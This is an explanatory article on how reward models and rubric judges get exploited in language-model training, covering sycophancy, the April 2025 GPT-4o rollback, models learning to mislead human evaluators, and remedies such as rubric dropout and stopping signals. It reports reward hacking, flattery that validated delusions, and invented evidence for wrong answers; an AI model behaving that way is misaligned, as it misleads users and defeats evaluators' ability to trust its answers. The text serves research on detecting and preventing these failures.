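Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with 500 to 1,000 additional training pairs for each feature. In each pair, they left the winning answer alone and had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the losing one. On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on the general benchmark RewardBench. The results varied a lot between features:

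| Feature | Change in how often reward models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The training clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the change in disagreement could be chance. A slight deterioration for structure would make sense, however, because the new pairs add structure only to losing answers, which teaches the reward model to penalise structure rather than ignore it. The model then disagrees more with people when they prefer structure. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches automatically for the features to correct but builds its corrective pairs in the same way,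 so it carries the same risk.

Correcting one feature can also change another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers think that confidence became another way to earn a high score once length was penalised. A simpler possibility is that the model shortened its answers by leaving out caveats.

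A test on the reward model alone would have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. This is because the trained model writes new answers, and the fixed set doesn't show which kinds it will write more often. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias rather than moved it. They advise optimising a language model against the corrected reward model, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of its new answers.

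## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the updated model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days, the company withdrew it because it was too flattering.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer when the user objects, but it can also flatter users by contradicting them. For example, it might answer "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you." *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) calls this social sycophancy, because the model affirms the person rather than the statement.

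### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

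Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally gave good results. An A/B test also went well. OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged such behaviour.

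OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good results. It released the model because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

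OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI announced all this within a week of the withdrawal, so these were untested plans.

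### How much the thumbs ratings explain

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said more cautiously that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the problem, but that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

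Changes that are harmless separately can cause sycophancy together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and the flattering answer scores 0.3 points higher on the new thumbs reward. The candid answer still leads by 0.1 overall. Then suppose another change, such as fresher data, reduces its lead on the main reward to 0.2. The candid answer would still lead without the thumbs reward, but with both changes the flattering one leads by 0.1. Removing either change would solve the problem, so it would be misleading to blame only one.

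To measure how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy, OpenAI would have to compare versions trained with and without them. Neither account reports such a comparison. It is also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. The earlier account says that OpenAI already used them to teach its models, while the later one describes an additional reward. These statements could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another part of training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

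There are good theoretical reasons to suspect approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited data and training finds the exact optimum. In this case, for any two answers,

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

where β is the weight on staying close to the original model. Suppose evaluators prefer flattering answers to candid ones only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. If the model originally flattered people in 20% of its answers and β is 0.1, it will flatter them in 65% after training. With β at 0.05, it will do so in 93%. This happens even though the reward model has made no mistake. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the formula can't tell us how much the thumbs ratings changed GPT-4o.

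The episode shows that users in an A/B test can approve of a model that its developer later finds too sycophantic to keep. People may enjoy praise at first and tire of it after several conversations, or most users may have liked the update until the end while a minority complained. OpenAI's accounts give no figures that would settle this.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues measured how sycophantic models were, then tested how this affected people. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

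The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic replies, on a scale from 1 to 7:

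| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply credited to a human or AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

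Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

This is strong evidence that sycophantic replies influence people and win more approval than disapproving ones. The experiments can't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer, because the researchers left out neutral replies, which people tended to read as approval. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The effect on judgement is easier to interpret in the imagined conflicts, where Reddit readers had found the person at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves.

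A friendlier tone did not change how much the replies influenced people's judgement of the conflict. People who were told that a reply came from an AI rated it as less trustworthy and lower in quality, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

In the live chats, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. But people can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference. A developer might therefore learn more by asking users whether a model agrees too readily than by asking whether they like it.

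### A more accurate model that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They left one version alone and gave the others instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Then they tested all four:

| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after a user repeatedly objects | Tells both sides of a conflict they are not at fault |
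|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The columns for correct answers come from different sets of questions, so they can't be compared with each other. But the versions did about equally well when nobody pressed them, which suggests that the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure rather than its knowledge. The default version was already fairly sycophantic. On questions about language research, where 50% agreement would be neutral, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

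In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The deliberately sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the default.

Another 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. People who used the objective version added the most words, but the quality of the final emails was about the same in all four groups. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and a language model graded the emails.

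Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, so their results don't show whether people would prefer wrong answers to right ones. The versions may also have differed in warmth, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more polite version might be accurate and still win approval. Otherwise, a developer has to choose between the two.

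### When a sycophantic adviser still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

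The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. But talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The other 38% of the arguments may have included points people had overlooked. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

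The researchers also told a version of the chatbot to make people feel confident in the view they already leaned toward. The share of arguments supporting that view rose to 77%, and the chatbot no longer brought people significantly closer together. Participants didn't prefer the extra sycophancy either, rating this version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a sycophantic adviser can be better than none but worse than a candid one. People may also be more open to counterarguments about a tax bill than about a quarrel with a friend. But even impersonal tasks may carry some risk. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency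 to interpret new information as support for what one already believes.

The experiments suggest that approval rises as a model goes from critical to about as sycophantic as today's defaults, and then levels off or falls slightly. Training a candid model on approval would therefore reward it for becoming more sycophantic, at least up to that point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024, so sycophancy was still normal a year after OpenAI withdrew its update.

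### Training that raises approval but not correctness

These researchers changed a model's instructions instead of training it on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already tested the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about a long text and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

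| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In one of them, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The question-answering model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

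The time limits probably made the problem worse, since the texts were about 5,000 tokens long and few people could read one in three minutes. But users often don't check answers carefully either. The programming result is less direct evidence about approval, because Wen and colleagues used simple tests instead of human verdicts during training. The correlation between the tests and human verdicts was only moderate, at 0.59, although the correlation between two human evaluators was hardly any higher, at 0.63.

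A much larger project has since produced a similar pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter model to play characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Seven of the eight released versions increased people's use of the chatbot. But an earlier version, from just before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size. On one programming test, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%. The two models also differed in their other training data, so the preference for engaging replies may not explain the whole gap.

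### What user feedback is good for

OpenAI still defends thumbs ratings because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users also noticed the problem that OpenAI's tests had missed within days of the update. Approval can reward real improvements too. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points.

Live use of Meta's chatbot exposed a problem that a reward model had missed. The reward model rated the chatbot's twelfth version above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, an unusually high figure. But in a week-long A/B test, active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people may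 spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them.

Conversations with users can also reveal specific faults. Meta's chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The team collected examples from live conversations and trained the model to correct the fault, which reduced failures from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. The team could easily check whether a reply was in the right language, so it didn't have to rely on users' approval to know the correction had worked.

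Nie and colleagues were more careful with thumbs-ups. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up and used its predictions to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate. They did not end up using the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, and they say it is an open question how to do that well. A developer can also keep the ratings out of training and use them only to find problems, much as Medicare took its pain questions out of the payment formula. This removes the direct reward for flattery, but the developer can still reward flattery by releasing whichever version users like best.

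## Training models on lists of quality criteria

Developers can train a model on specific criteria for a good answer instead of an overall verdict. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a weighted list of these criteria, called a rubric. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. This lets developers reward specific behaviours directly. For example, a developer who has learned that evaluators prefer answers with headings can add "uses headings" to every rubric.

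### How a list becomes a reward

The formula is

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some lists also name faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

Developers train models on lists of quality criteria for tasks like medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Hiring experts to write the lists is expensive, so language models often write them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Several criteria check the facts, but one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". One requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, while another requires a numbered list of at least three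 anatomical factors.

Suppose a simplified list for this question has three criteria:

- The answer says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 (weight 5).
- It explains that a ligament in the elbow strengthens as the child grows (weight 3).
- It leaves out unrelated details about treatment (weight 2).

An answer that gives only the age range earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The model then adds "Older children's elbows are different." A careful judge would still give the answer 0.7, because it doesn't mention the ligament. A lenient judge would assume that the new sentence refers to the ligament and give the answer 1.0.

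The rubric studies described here train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. If three answers earn 0.7 and the one with the vague sentence earns 1.0, the average is 0.775, and the vague answer is 1.73 standard deviations above it. Training makes that answer more probable, just as it would if the answer contained a real explanation. A similar sentence would fit many other medical questions, so the model can earn reward on those in the same way.

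In this case the criterion was sound but the judge misread it, which a better judge would fix. A list can also omit a criterion it needs, and only changing the list would fix that. If the answer met all three criteria but also made a false claim about the cause of the injury, even a perfect judge would give it 1.0, because nothing on the list penalises false claims.

### Quality can peak while the score keeps rising

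*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward before quality suffers. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell.

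One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Quality then followed the formula

quality = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the strength of the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 lowers it to 0.75. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd with β log d.

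Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average

rise in quality = rise in proxy × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

where V is the variance. With equal variances, quality rises by half a point for every point of proxy reward. That is disappointing, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues think it fell because optimisation produced answers unlike the ones the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model would go on rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

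Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

More preference data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that improvement by only about 40%. The results clearly rule out growth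 in proportion to the data, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. The experiments used the scores to select among finished answers, not to train a language model.

All this work used another model as the standard for quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out human mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only appears to do what the person wanted.

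### When the judge misreads a criterion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often training exploits a judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same lists of criteria.

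Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. These show what the model is currently learning. The last column gives the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
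| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even when a judge is right about 83% of the time, training makes answers that benefit from its mistakes more common, so by the end most of the new credits GPT-4o-mini gave were undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points on the medical questions.

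The judge made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. The vague sentence about elbows would get credit through the second kind of mistake. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

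The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of medical answers marked by experts, its members matched the experts' marks with scores of 79.7 to 80.9 on a 100-point accuracy measure, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 80.2. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3, so the rise in rejected credits during its runs is harder to attribute to the panel's mistakes.

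### When the list leaves out what matters

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions using GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel judged with the lists, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the lists, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

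| Quality rated without the list | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The lists explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. The facts an answer should include are easy to list, but nobody can list every way it might be wrong or irrelevant. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

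Longer answers also contained more false claims. But among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria rewarding content did not have a higher share of false claims. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. A patient could still be worse off, since one false claim may matter more than several extra true ones.

The result depends partly on the instructions for judging without a list. The panel had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it lowers the scores of the kind of answer the lists had encouraged. On prompts from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, the overall rating fell by much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

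Using a better judge during training reduces the damage but doesn't fix the flaws in the list. For the science questions, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a list.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one training has exploited. This is why Wang and colleagues, who separate quality from bias and noise, rewarded only one quirk in each run:

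training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer showed the quirk and 0 otherwise. The researchers used the ordinary judge's score as their measure of quality. In six of eight runs, the model exploited the quirk, and the training score kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the quirk may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

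A quirk also spread more slowly if it was hard to produce. One quirk was a format that the model managed in 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other quirks. A larger bonus made the model discover the format sooner, but did not speed up its spread afterwards.

The researchers then tested the models trained on medical questions on HealthBench, and those trained to follow instructions on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following:

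| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

The medical model lost only part of its improvement with the bonus for certain words, but self-praise left it worse than before training. A general chat test with a language-model judge did not detect the damage to instruction-following. The self-praising model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias and 10.3 for the original. Wang and colleagues suspect that the quirks matched the judge's preferences. A developer who checks one judge with another may therefore miss the problem if both have similar preferences.

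Comparing answers over time can work better. The researchers gave an agent the training answers and the combined scores, but not the ordinary judge's scores. By comparing early answers with late ones, the agent found the start of the exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six.

### Why a falling quality curve is a warning

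Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to questions from outside the training set. The difference between their scores is the proxy–gold gap, where "gold" means the best available measure of quality.

When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions, its scores from GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

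The size of the gap proves little, because the stronger judge may simply be strict. Its decline is more informative. Suppose

stronger judge's score = quality + c

where c is a constant bias. If c is −5 and quality goes from 36 to 33, the score goes from 31 to 28. Both fall by 3 points, because c cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A constant bias moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so it can't make the stronger judge's score fall while the training judge's score rises.

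The argument fails if the bias changes along with the answers. A judge that dislikes long answers, for example, would become harsher as the answers grew longer, even if they were just as useful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves can't rule this out. They also found that the late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, so at least part of the decline was probably real. On the science questions, every late answer also reached the length limit, so some may have lost marks because they were cut off.

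### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, hides a random part of the list of criteria at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. Testing uses the full list.

Suppose one answer leads the group on a single criterion with a weight of 6, and another leads on six criteria with a weight of 1 each. If dropout hides each criterion with a 50% chance, both answers have an average lead of 3. The first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.2. Dropout therefore rewards an answer that depends on one trick less reliably than one that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established explanation.

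The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria hidden | Medical, best | Medical, late | Medical gap, late | Science, best | Science, late | Science gap, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

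Hiding criteria narrowed the gap and slowed the decline but did not stop it. Hiding about 60% of the medical criteria was too much, and the late score fell to 27.7, slightly below the result with no dropout.

The science improvement of 6 to 7 points is fairly convincing, but the medical one may be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but the researchers repeated one medical run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model with about half the criteria hidden. The first run had a late score of 26.2, three points above the model trained without dropout, but the second scored 23.1, which was no improvement.

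Hiding a criterion does little if a near-duplicate remains visible. At a 50% dropout rate, two duplicates hidden independently are both hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group as a unit. This raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest gain came from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where repeated runs differed by about as much.

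A developer who can afford occasional checks by a stronger judge could more simply stop training when that judge's scores peak. On the science questions, the best model trained without dropout scored 67.5, about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but the developer needs it only for the checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the list in its prompt, and the developer calculates the probability the model assigns to the same answers without the list. When this probability stops rising, training has stopped teaching the model to write such answers without the list. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training score kept rising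 almost to the end, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked.

### Repairing the list before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the list. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find such omissions before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, another confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the list to catch it. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted change.

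In one example, a list checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired list adds a check on the continent. In another example, a vague criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

The researchers tested the repaired lists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The lists identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for lists written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best alternative method. This is only indirect evidence about training, because a trained model's answers may have faults that none of the tested answers contain. In a more direct test, models trained on the repaired lists performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing lists. The method still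 relies on a language model to recognise bad answers, so it will miss any defect that model doesn't detect.

### Where training on lists raised quality

Rubric training often helps before it starts to do harm, and sometimes the benefit lasts. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model improved from 0.214 to 0.319 on HealthBench when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, and it kept nearly all of that gain. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the model reached 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain because of the judge's errors.

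But HealthBench also grades answers against lists, and about three-quarters of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something. The same model's HealthBench score rose while its overall rating without a list fell. Both that rise and the one from 42.8 to 47.4 in Wang and colleagues' experiment are good evidence that the models covered more of what doctors thought an answer should include, but weaker evidence that the answers were better as a whole.

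The improvement on IFBench is less open to this objection, because the test checks whether a model followed instructions in ways that can be verified. But the improvement was small, from 31.7 to 33.3, and the same model's score on the general chat test fell from 10.3 to 8.5. A clearer test of medical quality would have doctors compare answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

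## What repeated rounds of training do to the measurement

Developers often train a model toward winning behaviours, collect new comparisons, look for winning behaviours again and train the next version. The new comparisons contain answers from the changed model, so the second list of winning behaviours can differ from the first even if evaluators still want the same things.

### The headings example, second round

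In the first round, half of the model's answers had headings, and these won 65% of comparisons with answers that lacked them. The developer then added headings to every answer. In the second round, the analyst fits

P(A wins) = σ(βz)

where z is 1 if only answer A has headings and −1 if only answer B does. Both answers now always have them, so z is zero in every pair and the formula gives 50% whatever the value of β. The votes fit evaluators who love headings as well as evaluators who hate them. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ between paired answers a dataset's "measurable preferences". Formatting occurred in 45% of their Arena data, which left plenty to measure.

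The estimate becomes much less precise well before the variation is gone. If 1% of answers still lacked headings, only about 20 of every 1,000 comparisons would pair an answer that has headings with one that doesn't, compared with 500 in the first round. The margin of error on a 65% win rate would grow from 4 percentage points to 21. Variation can also shrink when no one is trying to change a particular feature. Preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike, and *DIVE* (2025), which proposes a method for keeping them diverse, warns that this effect accumulates over repeated rounds.

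With headings gone from the list, other features move up. Suppose careful answers also tend to contain citations. Headings and citations each have a correlation of 0.30 with approval, and 0.50 with each other. In the first round, a regression with both gives each a standardized coefficient of (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.20. In the second round, headings are no longer in the regression, so the coefficient for citations rises to 0.30. Citations now look 50% more important, although neither the citations nor the evaluators have changed. A developer who follows the new list will add citations everywhere, and then another feature will move up. This could easily happen with real votes, since Zilinskas and colleagues found that many of the associations for formatting, length and language overlap. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that preference training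 can amplify a trait that accompanies quality even when evaluators don't prefer the trait itself.

Headings may have been useful even though they have disappeared from the list. Safety has little derived importance for airline passengers who all give it the same high score, but an airline that neglected it would soon have less satisfied passengers. The disappearance also doesn't mean the developer has solved the problem. If evaluators like headings for their own sake, the new model still beats the old one in 62% of comparisons without giving better answers, and the developer can't tell why from the new votes.

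Whether the headings stay depends on where training starts. If the developer continues from the latest model, they will probably stay, because nothing in the new data makes them more or less common. If the developer goes back to the original model and uses only the new comparisons, nothing trains the reward model to favour headings. The next version then uses them in half of its answers again, and headings return to the top of the list in the third round.

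### Stable models and optimal models

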